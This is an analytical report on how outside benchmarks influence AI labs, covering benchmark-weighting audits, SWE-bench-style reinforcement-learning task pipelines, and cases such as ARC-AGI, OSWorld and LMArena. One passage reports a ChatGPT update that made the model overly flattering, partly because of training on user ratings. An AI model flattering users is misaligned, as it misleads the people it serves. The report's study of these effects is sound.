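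A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then linked each test question to up to five activities. One question is when three bells that ring every 36, 40 and 48 seconds will next ring together. In the sample answer that Haupt and colleagues gave Claude, the top four activities for this question are, in order, solving problems, processing information, analysing data and scheduling work. The first activity has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. This gives each question one score for automation and one for augmentation.

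Few of the questions matched what workers wanted. When the judge assumed an AI would do the task alone, only 6 percent of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and augmentation. Between 27 and 29 percent fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement.

Maths questions did worst by the workers' standards. Haupt and colleagues plotted a sample of 317 questions, and each of the 52 maths questions did worse by those standards than at least one general-knowledge question. This does not show that maths is bad for AI to learn, because, as Haupt and colleagues point out, their measure leaves out consumers, students, scientists and the long-run benefits of innovation.

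To estimate improvability, they used EvoLM, a family of small models trained with different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Using the versions with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, they estimated the cost of raising the chance of a correct answer. Fine-tuning was the cheapest method for 50.3 percent of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4 percent and pretraining for 14.3 percent. Questions that responded best to pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that responded best to fine-tuning. If all questions carried equal weight, a lab would therefore concentrate on those that fine-tuning can fix.

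The noise estimates came from PolyPythias, a set of 410-million-parameter models trained the same way from different random starting points. Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and a set of school science questions varied most between runs. Even after a correction for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. HellaSwag's wrong answers are designed to look plausible to weak models, so a small change in training can change which answer a model picks.

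Both families of models are several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and Haupt and colleagues say they cannot tell which way this biases the results. A larger model might answer the easy questions reliably, which would reduce the noise, but tests for frontier models concentrate on harder questions, which could increase it. The cost estimates are also weak because all of EvoLM's fine-tuning examples were maths problems. The audit's estimate of $385 in fine-tuning for a 10 percent improvement on a question about trained dogs is therefore very unlikely to match what a lab would pay for examples about dogs.

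The value scores also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude, the new ranking of questions correlated with the old one at 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for augmentation, where 1 would mean the same order. Giving all five activities equal weight lowered the correlation for automation to 0.33. The maths result is more robust, since it also held when either of two human annotators linked a subset of 28 questions to activities. I would trust the audit on broad groups of questions but not on whether one question deserves more weight than another.

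A bigger obstacle to using it to promote augmentation is that the AI answers the questions alone. A multiple-choice question can score well on augmentation because it concerns an activity in which workers want to stay involved. Giving that question more weight rewards a lab for a model that is better at the activity, whether or not the model helps anyone else do it. *JobBench* (2026), which draws on the same survey, has a similar problem. It selects duties that experts want to delegate and presents this as "enhancement, not replacement", but the agent produces the finished work. A benchmark designer can use worker preferences to choose which work to test, but has to include people in the test to find out whether they do that work better with AI.

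### How a pull request becomes training material

A small Python library for reading bank statements might drop the last line of any file that doesn't end with a line break. A user reports the fault, a volunteer changes four lines of code and adds a test, and the maintainer merges the pull request. This fix could become a test task in SWE-bench, and a lab can also use it to train a model through reinforcement learning.

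Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud computing company, automated the collection of such tasks in *SWE-rebench* (2025). They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. Filters much like SWE-bench's, plus a limit of 15 changed files, reduced these to about 153,400, which would have included the volunteer's fix.

The next step is to get the old version of the library running. The SWE-bench team did this by hand, which limited them to a few well-known projects. Badertdinov and colleagues instead had a language model read the installation notes and write an installation recipe. If the installation fails, the model reads the error messages and revises the recipe. The result is a container, a sealed package that holds the library and everything it needs to run. A lab can start thousands of identical copies and discard each one after use. The method produced a working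 recipe for at least one task in 31 percent of repositories.

Software then runs the volunteer's test with and without the four-line fix, as SWE-bench does, to check that the test detects the fault. The collection has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, and *SWE-rebench* describes it as particularly suitable for reinforcement learning.

Bad tasks are a problem in training as well as in testing, because a faulty test can penalize a model for a correct fix. Badertdinov and colleagues used more than 3,800 of the human judgements collected for SWE-bench Verified to train a model that labels tasks automatically, so OpenAI's work on cleaning up a test also helped others sort training material. The labels are rough, however. The model was 79 percent accurate in judging whether an issue was clear, while always giving the more common answer would have been about 80 percent accurate. It was 67 percent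 accurate in judging whether the tests were fair.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used the collection to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before training, they removed large changes, unclear issues and tasks that required the model to guess a name. They also ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped any task whose results varied. These filters left 7,249 tasks.

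In the bank-statement task, the model receives the user's report and a fresh copy of the container. It can search the files, run commands, edit the code and submit its work. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, with a deduction if the model takes too many steps. The model makes ten separate attempts at each task.

If three of the ten attempts pass, the average reward is 0.3, leaving aside any deductions. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.46. Each successful attempt gets a value of about +1.5, and each failed one about −0.65. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to label which steps helped. Over thousands of tasks, steps that tend to lead to passing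 tests become more common.

If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, Golubev and colleagues discard the group because there is nothing to compare. Training tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. Mia Glaese of OpenAI described a similar condition for benchmarks to become widely used.

Before training, the model solved about 11 percent of SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it wrote commands in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on 6,548 of its own successful attempts raised the score to about 20 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39 percent. The gains carried over to two monthly sets of fresh tasks that Golubev and colleagues had kept out of training, where scores rose from about 15 percent to 35 and 32 percent.

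The tests can also produce error messages, which explain a failure in a way that a reward of 0 or 1 does not. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) feed these messages into further attempts and train on those attempts too, still using the tests for the reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward whenever tests are available, with signals that are easier to compute, such as similarity to the human fix, only as a supplement.

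### Faults made to order

Real pull requests are limited in number, and many lack usable tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) closely followed SWE-bench's method and obtained 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) found a way to make far more tasks. Several of SWE-bench's creators, including John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and Ofir Press, were on the SWE-smith team.

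SWE-smith reverses the order of work in SWE-bench, which finds a fault that somebody fixed and then tries to install the old software. SWE-smith installs a current version, checks that most of its tests pass, and then breaks it. A language model can insert a mistake into a function, or a simple program can delete a condition or swap one operator for another. A model can also undo an old fix, so the bank-statement library could lose its last line again. Yang and colleagues keep a change if it makes at least one passing test fail. They then have a language model write a bug report in the style of a real user.

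This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The money covered written reports for only about 10,000 of the faults, but reports for all of them would have added little more than $1,000. All the tasks from one repository share a container, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench's method would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes for as many tasks.

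SWE-smith had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of the tasks, then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model to imitate 5,016 successful attempts, without using reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2 percent, the best at the time for a model with openly available weights. The training material excluded SWE-bench's 12 repositories, so the gain did not come from practising on the test's own projects.

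Researchers disagree about how good artificial faults are for training. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 500 successful records from SWE-smith, and it scored about eight points higher than SWE-Gym had reported with a training set of the same size. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found slightly worse results with SWE-smith than with SWE-Gym, though SWE-smith is much larger, and concluded that real tasks make better training data. Its own agent, trained on real tasks, reached 64 percent on Verified, but it started from a different model, so comparing that score with SWE-smith's 40.2 percent overstates the effect of the data.

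### What AI companies say about their training

The clearest evidence that a frontier developer used such work is the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team names SWE-smith and SWE-rebench among the projects that supplied its "strong foundation of seed tasks". The team inserted new bugs into the software from these collections and ended up with about 800,000 checkable tasks. It used successful attempts at such tasks in training and reported the finished model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Binyuan Hui of the Qwen team also co-authored SWE-smith, so Qwen had a direct link to the university group behind it.

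Other companies describe the same kind of task without such a direct link. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek searched millions of issue and pull request pairs and used 24,667 coding tasks to train its model. An agent running on DeepSeek's own model set up the software. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on another Chinese model, reports that the developers built more than 10,000 containers from real issues in nine programming languages.

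The chip maker NVIDIA also trains models. Its paper *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's ability to "autonomously solve GitHub issues". As in the bank-statement example, an agent attempts the task in a container, the project's tests are run on the result, and the reward is 0 or 1. The reward does not measure how well the model works with a user.

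NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) shows that a benchmark score can influence a lab's work while missing some of a model's progress. The developers trained a model to use outside tools in a simulated setting and tracked it on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for that skill. Its score rose from 48 to 56. More training continued to improve how much of each task the model covered, but the official score stopped rising because it counts a task only above a threshold. The developers clearly still cared about the official score, and they leave open whether longer training would have raised it.

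Companies now also sell training tasks in SWE-bench's format. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, tested tasks from their employer, the data company Surge AI. Experts had written new requests for changes to real repositories, with hidden tests in the SWE-bench format. Training on these tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9 to 92.1 percent, but its score on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, going from 73.3 to 72.8 percent. Surge AI has an interest in showing that its data works, so the flat result on Verified is more persuasive than the gain. It shows that training on tasks in a benchmark's format doesn't necessarily raise scores on every benchmark that uses that format.

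These reports do not establish how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in general terms, as products of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on preferences. That description would fit training on pull requests, but also many other methods.

Ready-made training tasks can matter more than an item's weight in a score. In the two-item example, both items had an improvability of 1, and the lab improved autonomy by 0.91. If ready-made tasks raise the improvability of autonomy to 4 and leave that of augmentation at 1, the best weight for autonomy rises only from 0.91 to 0.98, but the expected improvement in autonomy rises from 0.91 to 3.9. The expected improvement in augmentation stays at 0.67.

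*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) notes that benchmarks for agents often favour tasks that are easy to specify or verify. Such tasks are convenient for test writers and give labs something to train on, which may help explain the bias.

### Why a human participant does not fit into the training loop

Suppose a small group publishes a test in which bookkeepers look for double payments with a model's help, and a lab wants to train on it. If the lab uses as many tasks as Golubev and colleagues did, with ten attempts at each, one pass through the tasks takes 72,490 attempts. At half an hour each, that is about 36,000 hours of bookkeepers' time, or 20 working years, and at $30 an hour it costs more than $1 million.

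A frontier lab could afford that. Speed is a harder problem, because a model makes many attempts at once during training. According to the *Landscape* survey, Qwen3-Coder, an earlier Alibaba model, trained in 20,000 environments in parallel. To do the same with people, a lab would need 20,000 bookkeepers available whenever the model was ready for another round.

Individual attempts are also no longer comparable when the model works with real people. The ten attempts at the bank-statement task start from identical containers, so any difference in the result comes from what the model did or from chance. A bookkeeper who has found the double payment once will remember it the next time. The lab could use ten different bookkeepers, but if three succeed, they may be the three with the most experience, and training would then reinforce whatever the model happened to tell them. These differences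 average out with enough people, but using more people makes every update slower and more expensive. Some benefits, such as what the bookkeeper learns from the model, may not show up for weeks.

Scoring is only part of the difficulty, since labs can already train on work that no simple program can check. In Mehta and Chen's study, a language model graded four of the five sets of training tasks, using experts' answers or lists of requirements. *Nemotron 3 Super* used a separate model to judge replies during training, as a stand-in for human feedback. Such a model can grade whether an explanation of a double payment is correct and polite. But it receives only what the AI produced, so it cannot grade whether the bookkeeper then caught the next double payment herself.

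A lab could replace the bookkeeper with a simulated user. The Qwen team did something like this on a small scale. It had an agent play the user and try out the code in a model's replies, so it could discard replies that didn't work. The agent checked whether the code moved the task forward, which is easier to simulate than a person's understanding of the code.

A lab without a substitute for the person can still use the score to choose between finished models. Testing three candidates with 200 bookkeepers each, at half an hour per person, takes 300 hours instead of 36,000. The lab can then release the version that helped people most, but it still has to work out for itself how to train a better one.

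## How much of the labs' direction can be credited to outside benchmarks?

If a university team publishes a bookkeeping test in January and a frontier lab launches a bookkeeping agent in December, an outsider can't tell from the dates alone whether the test influenced the lab. The test may have given the lab the idea. Or the lab may have spent two years planning the agent because accountants kept asking for one, and used the test because it needed a score to report at the launch.

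A benchmark could influence a lab's direction (whether it pursues an ability at all), the timing, or the form the ability takes. For an accounting agent, timing could mean a release in December instead of two years later, and form could mean whether the agent closes the accounts alone or checks unusual payments with the bookkeeper.

A benchmark could be credited with setting a lab's direction if the lab started work on an ability only after the test appeared and had no customers asking for it. A statement by someone who made the decision would be stronger evidence. Evidence that a benchmark affected timing would be a jump in effort soon after a lab took up the test, when neither new revenue nor a new training method explains the jump equally well. Influence on the form an ability takes is easier to detect because benchmarks have quirks. If the bookkeeping test contains only British invoices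 and the lab's agent is much better with pounds than with dollars, the difference probably comes from the test rather than from customer demand.

### Coding agents

Labs were working on code at least two years before SWE-bench.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which uses OpenAI's Codex model to suggest code as a programmer types |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT, free software that makes GPT-4 work through tasks alone, appears and becomes popular |
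| October 2023 | The Princeton-led team publishes SWE-bench |
| March 2024 | Cognition launches Devin |
| July 2024 | Microsoft tells investors that Copilot is a larger business than all of GitHub was when Microsoft bought it in 2018 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes SWE-bench Verified |
| October 2024 | Anthropic launches an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 49 percent on Verified |
| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, its coding agent |
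| Mid-2025 | OpenAI gets "very serious" about messy real-world code, according to its president |

AI for programmers was already a large business before OpenAI finished cleaning up the SWE-bench tasks, so SWE-bench can't have given the labs the idea of selling it.

It is more plausible that SWE-bench turned the labs from assistants towards agents. Copilot helped a programmer who was still writing the code, whereas Devin took on a whole task. SWE-bench came out between the two and scored only whole tasks. But half a year before SWE-bench came out, AutoGPT had already shown that many people wanted software that works alone, and when Copilot launched in 2021, models were too weak for anyone to sell such software.

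In Latent Space's *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents* (2024), Erik Schluntz, who led Anthropic's SWE-bench entry, explains why he took up the benchmark. His team's job was to find out what customers wanted from the models and make it happen. He was interested in coding agents and knew start-ups were building them on Claude, so he looked for a good way to measure them. Colleagues had already tried SWE-bench. In his account, customer demand came first and the benchmark was a way to measure progress. He has some reason to tell it that way, since a company would rather be seen as following its customers than a leaderboard.

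Reporting on OpenAI suggests that customers and competition also influenced its direction. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that programmers had helped make ChatGPT a multibillion-dollar business, and that OpenAI was putting more effort into coding tools because Anthropic was competing for these customers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the same push in a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI had always had the best results in programming competitions, but it was behind on real companies' messy code, which its models had never been exposed to. Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to list the gaps and build training environments to close them, including practice at "being interrupted in weird ways".

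OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified almost a year before that. If the benchmark had determined when labs acted, OpenAI should have been among the first. The test may have hidden the problem. Its repositories are popular and well maintained, and Schluntz calls the tasks "a very limited subset" of real engineering. It is also possible that OpenAI acted only when it began losing programmers to Anthropic.

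These explanations can overlap, because a public score lets everyone see which lab is ahead. Latent Space described Anthropic's 49 percent as a win "on OpenAI's turf", and that could have made OpenAI move faster. But the same podcast dates programmers' switch to Claude to July 2024, three months before that score, so OpenAI could have learned from its customers that it was falling behind.

There is better evidence that outside benchmarks influence the form of what labs build. For SWE-bench, Anthropic's engineers gave Claude one tool to run commands and another to edit files. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes mixed up file locations after moving to another folder, so the engineers made the editing tool require the full location every time. According to Latent Space, Anthropic later refined these tools and released them to customers with its computer-use feature. Anthropic also published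 the exact instructions it had given the model so that customers could build on them.

The score slightly affected those instructions. Schluntz says a colleague wrote a more detailed version that did better on the hardest tasks but worse overall than his simpler one, because it made the model overthink easy tasks. He calls the difference very small, but a benchmark with more hard tasks could have favoured the detailed version. By contrast, any customer's project would eventually have exposed the mix-up over folders.

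Labs have also kept SWE-bench's unit of work. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes a Codex agent that works alone for up to 30 minutes and returns a complete pull request, which closely resembles a SWE-bench task. OpenAI trained the agent beyond competitive programming to match real engineering, and its developers talk of moving from pairing with an AI to delegating to one. But programmers were submitting their work as pull requests long before anyone tested models on them, so OpenAI might have arrived at the same design without the benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen team documents the use of SWE-bench-style tasks in training, which is firmer evidence because it links the benchmark's method directly to a model.

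OpenAI kept building coding agents after it withdrew from Verified in February 2026, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company planned to extend Codex to everyone who works on a computer. Its direction therefore did not depend on that test. Labs also look beyond academic tests. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have asked Cognition to run its Junior Dev benchmark on their models before release. Cognition buys models from the labs, so the labs can learn from its test what a customer will think.

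### CASP and AlphaFold

Biologists have run a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. CASP's organisers, a small group of academics led by John Moult, collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet published. Entrants predict each shape from the amino acid sequence alone. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, won in 2018 with AlphaFold. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which is roughly the accuracy of a laboratory measurement.

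DeepMind clearly worked towards CASP, but the contest had run for more than twenty years before DeepMind started the project in 2016. By then DeepMind had developed strong learning methods and had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that protein folding had interested him since he was a student in the 1990s. Biologists had also built up a public archive of about 170,000 measured structures that a learning system could train on. These facts explain why DeepMind chose the problem and why it started when it did, and CASP adds little to that explanation.

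CASP let a company from outside biology prove its method in a blind test that biologists already trusted. That may have made protein folding more attractive than an equally important problem without such a test. CASP may also have influenced the design of AlphaFold 2, which predicted mainly single chains in one fixed shape, the kind of prediction that CASP emphasised at the time. But the archive of protein structures used to train the system also consists mostly of fixed shapes, so the system might have been much the same without CASP.

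### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years the puzzles had little visible effect on frontier labs. Chollet said that scores had taken four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024).

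In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the nonprofit tested o3 at two levels of computing at OpenAI's direction. It presented the results at an OpenAI event with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, a head of research. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. Altman said the result came from a general effort, not from specific work on the test. His account can be consistent with that training if the puzzles were a small part of a large stock of training tasks.

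The main rival explanation is that OpenAI had found a new way to train models. In September 2024 it had released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and was strong in mathematics and code. A model of that kind would probably have improved at Chollet's puzzles whether or not OpenAI cared about them. After o3, reporting ARC-AGI scores became normal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists four labs that published them in their model cards in 2025: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

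In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a third version made up of small games without instructions, which the model has to work out by playing. Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1 percent, Semafor reported. ARC Prize then went through 160 recorded games and the accompanying written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out where the models had gone wrong, which most benchmark makers don't do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

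OpenAI says this outside group's analysis inspired it to examine the problem itself, and it reported that two settings changes had tripled its score. This is the most direct evidence of influence in any of these cases, though it concerns one investigation and not a company's strategy.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark with the standard scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a "harness") and 99.9 percent with a second one. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness even with its reasoning setting at "none".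 That was 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

Memory between moves therefore explains much of the difference between Astra's two scores, but not the whole rise since the spring. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent in the standard harness, so Astra itself must be a much better model. It is unclear whether ARC-AGI-3 caused that improvement. OpenAI says Sol had already beaten commercial video games in other harnesses. Better memory also helps with any long task, including the coding and office work that customers pay for. OpenAI did value the result as publicity, and its launch post for Astra quotes praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation.

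### OSWorld and Terminal-Bench

OSWorld, published in April 2024 by a team led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, tests whether an agent can use an ordinary computer. The agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. A program then inspects the computer to check whether the work is right. People completed about 72 percent of the original tasks and the best model about 12 percent.

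Anthropic released its computer-use feature six months after OSWorld came out and reported an OSWorld score for it. The benchmark let Anthropic compare its model with others, but there is little sign that it gave Anthropic the idea, despite the timing. OpenAI had pursued the same goal in 2016 with Universe, software for training agents through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to build the feature. A customer-support team may have no engineers to connect an AI to its systems, Schluntz told Latent Space, but it can give the AI a browser that is already logged in. Anthropic's launch post names six companies, including Asana and DoorDash, that had begun to try the feature on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps.

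Terminal-Bench is an even clearer case of a test that followed the products. Researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit, released it in May 2025 to test agents that type commands into a text window. Anthropic had previewed Claude Code in February and OpenAI had released Codex CLI in April, and both work this way. The benchmark caught on quickly, probably because the labs already had products to test with it.

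Terminal-Bench may still have influenced what the labs worked on within that field. Outsiders can contribute tasks, and John Yang of SWE-bench told Snorkel AI that he found this "very compelling" because frontier models are then tested on those tasks. Somebody who maintains an obscure tool can get labs to notice that their agents fail at using it. This influence is modest, but it takes the contributor only a few hours of work.

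### LMArena and Llama 4

Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, in 2023. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Unlike SWE-bench, it measures which answer people prefer, but not whether the answer helped them do anything.

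Meta went furthest in pursuing a high ranking on LMArena. In April 2025 it announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second there. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. When LMArena later added the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. LMArena let some companies do this and publish only the score they liked. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after the launch would gradually correct this, but the announcement would already have used the inflated score. Singh and colleagues also found that training on questions from the site could more than double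 a model's win rate on a similar test. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena disputed parts of their analysis.

Labs would want likeable answers even without LMArena, because likeable answers bring back paying users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and it partly blamed training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So a model can become overly flattering without any outside ranking. But commercial demand doesn't explain why Meta tuned a special version of its model to score well on LMArena and did not release that version to customers. This also shows a limit on what a small group can achieve, since a lab can build one model for a test and release another.

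### The benchmarks that labs ignored

All of these benchmarks became famous, which makes them a poor sample for judging how much influence benchmarks have. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 benchmarks, of which 100 happen to fit what labs already plan to build. If the labs take up 18 of those and 2 of the other 900, there will be 20 famous benchmarks, and in each case the labs will appear to have followed an outsider's lead. In 18 of the 20 they will have been going that way already. (These numbers are made up.)

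Many benchmarks fail to catch on, though the exact proportion is unknown. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which covered 3,765 benchmarks, found that a significant fraction of them had been used in only a small number of independent studies. Its data were incomplete, so it may overstate the problem. Eriksson and colleagues add that new benchmarks struggle to compete with the authority of well-known ones, and that some become standards by accident because they came out alongside a popular model.

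Influence is also very unequal. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied 134 benchmarks with public papers, code and data. They gave each benchmark an authority score of log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars), where stars are bookmarks by GitHub users, and divided that score among the institutions behind the benchmark. The Gini coefficient of the institutions' scores, which is 0 when all have the same amount and close to 1 when one has nearly everything, was 0.89. Three countries produced 83 percent of the benchmarks.

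Logarithms shrink the gap between famous and obscure benchmarks, so such a high figure suggests that a few institutions helped create many of the tests. But a language model guessed the authors' affiliations, and nobody merged different spellings of the same institution. More importantly, citations and stars measure attention from researchers and programmers, not decisions by labs.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks that appear in at least two of five recent release reports, assuming that labs chose them as important evidence of ability. This is a reasonable way to decide which tests to audit, but it is weaker evidence of what guided the labs, because a release report is partly an advertisement. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how researchers can "make their own luck" by choosing benchmarks and set-ups that suit their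 models. A lab may therefore report a benchmark because it suits the model, even if it didn't guide the model's development.

A fairer comparison would be between benchmarks by the same maker, and John Yang's work comes close to providing one. After SWE-bench, he helped create both CodeClash and ProgramBench. He told Snorkel AI that people had not taken up CodeClash as much as ProgramBench, even though he thinks CodeClash's open-ended contests cope better with saturation. He suggests this is partly because people want tasks with more economic value. Yang's reputation was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, and his explanation fits the view that labs choose tests that suit their business. But this is only one pair of benchmarks, and CodeClash might also be harder to run or explain.

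In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined what kinds of work popular benchmarks leave out. They collected 522 prominent benchmarks, including 166 that at least two of five labs had reported with their flagship models. They used a language model to check each benchmark's paper for six features of work in organisations, such as knowledge spread among several people, limits on who may decide, and conflicting interests. Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23 percent, were described in their papers as including any of these features. Even OpenAI's GDPval, which uses tasks from real professions, had none, because the model works alone with all its materials provided.

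Tests with these features do exist. Barres and colleagues also gathered 523 conference papers on benchmarks that involved organisations or games, and 77 percent claimed at least one of the six features. Only 48 of the 523 were among the prominent benchmarks. This suggests that labs and leading conferences pass over such tests, but to be sure, one would need to know how often ordinary benchmark papers become prominent. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI labs with experts' work for training and testing, so they have a commercial interest in demand for new kinds of test.

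Benchmark developers claimed one of these features for 1 of 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023, compared with 42 of 129 from 2026. Companies began using agents for office work over the same years, so the increase could be another case of benchmarks following products.

### Benchmarks and the job market

If labs simply built what benchmarks measured, their products would have the same gaps as the benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* identifies those gaps by comparing 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against data on employment and pay. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to a US government database of occupations, and human annotators agreed with about 90 percent of the matches they checked.

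Most of the benchmark tasks are in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US jobs. People do 88 percent of management tasks and 70 percent of legal tasks on computers, yet management made up only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3 percent. SWE-bench has tasks in 13 percent of the broad fields of work in the database, OSWorld in 30 percent and Terminal-Bench in 39 percent. GDPval, which a lab wrote, has the widest coverage at 48 percent.

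Labs' unusual success at programming doesn't show that benchmarks led them there. Code is easy to check, which helps both in writing tests and in training models. This could explain both the many coding benchmarks and the strong coding agents, even if neither had much effect on the other. Programmers' willingness to pay would give labs another reason to build these agents.

Older examples give stronger support to the idea that outside benchmarks can steer research. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the US standards institute NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge in the 1990s to attract researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. It also describes how chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to focus on searching ahead through possible moves, and cites the view that today's deep learning would not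 have been possible without ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs from a university team. These benchmarks changed what researchers did. But NIST paid people to take part, and ImageNet supplied over a million training images as well as a test, which is much more than a small group offers if it publishes only a score.

### Direction, timing and form

The evidence that outside benchmarks set the labs' direction is weak. For code, computer use and protein folding, the lab had a strong reason to pursue the ability before it adopted the benchmark, and no employee in these sources names an ability that the lab would otherwise have ignored. SWE-bench is very unlikely to have made labs pursue coding. It could have strengthened their preference for agents that work alone, but so could AutoGPT's popularity, better models and customer demand. The labs do not publish their internal plans,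 so outsiders cannot fully rule out a larger effect.

Outside benchmarks could plausibly have a moderate effect on timing. A public score can expose a weakness and let competitors see it, and OpenAI acted on ARC Prize's analysis within months. SWE-bench may also have brought some work on coding agents forward by months. A gain of years is hard to believe, because OpenAI took almost a year after publishing SWE-bench Verified to start working seriously on messy code.

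There is stronger evidence that outside benchmarks affect how labs' products work than that they affect which products labs build. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for LMArena, Anthropic gave customers the tools it had refined for SWE-bench, and Qwen trained on tasks that academics had built with SWE-bench's method. Labs were going to build coding agents anyway, but benchmarks might influence whether those agents ask a question before they start, or explain their work so that the programmer learns something. A small group that wants AI to augment people therefore has a better chance of changing how a planned product works than of persuading a lab to build a different one.

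## How can one measure whether an AI makes a person more capable?

The simplest way to test whether an AI makes a bookkeeper more capable is to compare her work on tasks she does with it and tasks she does without it. But she might do better with the AI only because she copies its answers, in which case her employer no longer needs her. She might also do better at first but be unable to work without it a year later. A measure of augmentation has to detect both problems.

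### Scoring a person and an AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson want to solve part of this with centaur evaluations, which score a person and an AI as a pair. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains that whoever designs such a test has to choose the participants, the interface and the scoring rule. For the bookkeeping test, the participants might be 100 working bookkeepers with an hour's practice. The interface is what the person and the AI can each see and do. For example, the bookkeeper might see only the AI's answers, or also the invoice behind each one. The scoring rule turns the result into points and limits how much time and computing the pair can use.

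The Lab describes a pair's performance with a production function, which economists use to relate what goes into a process to what comes out:

Y = f(K, L)

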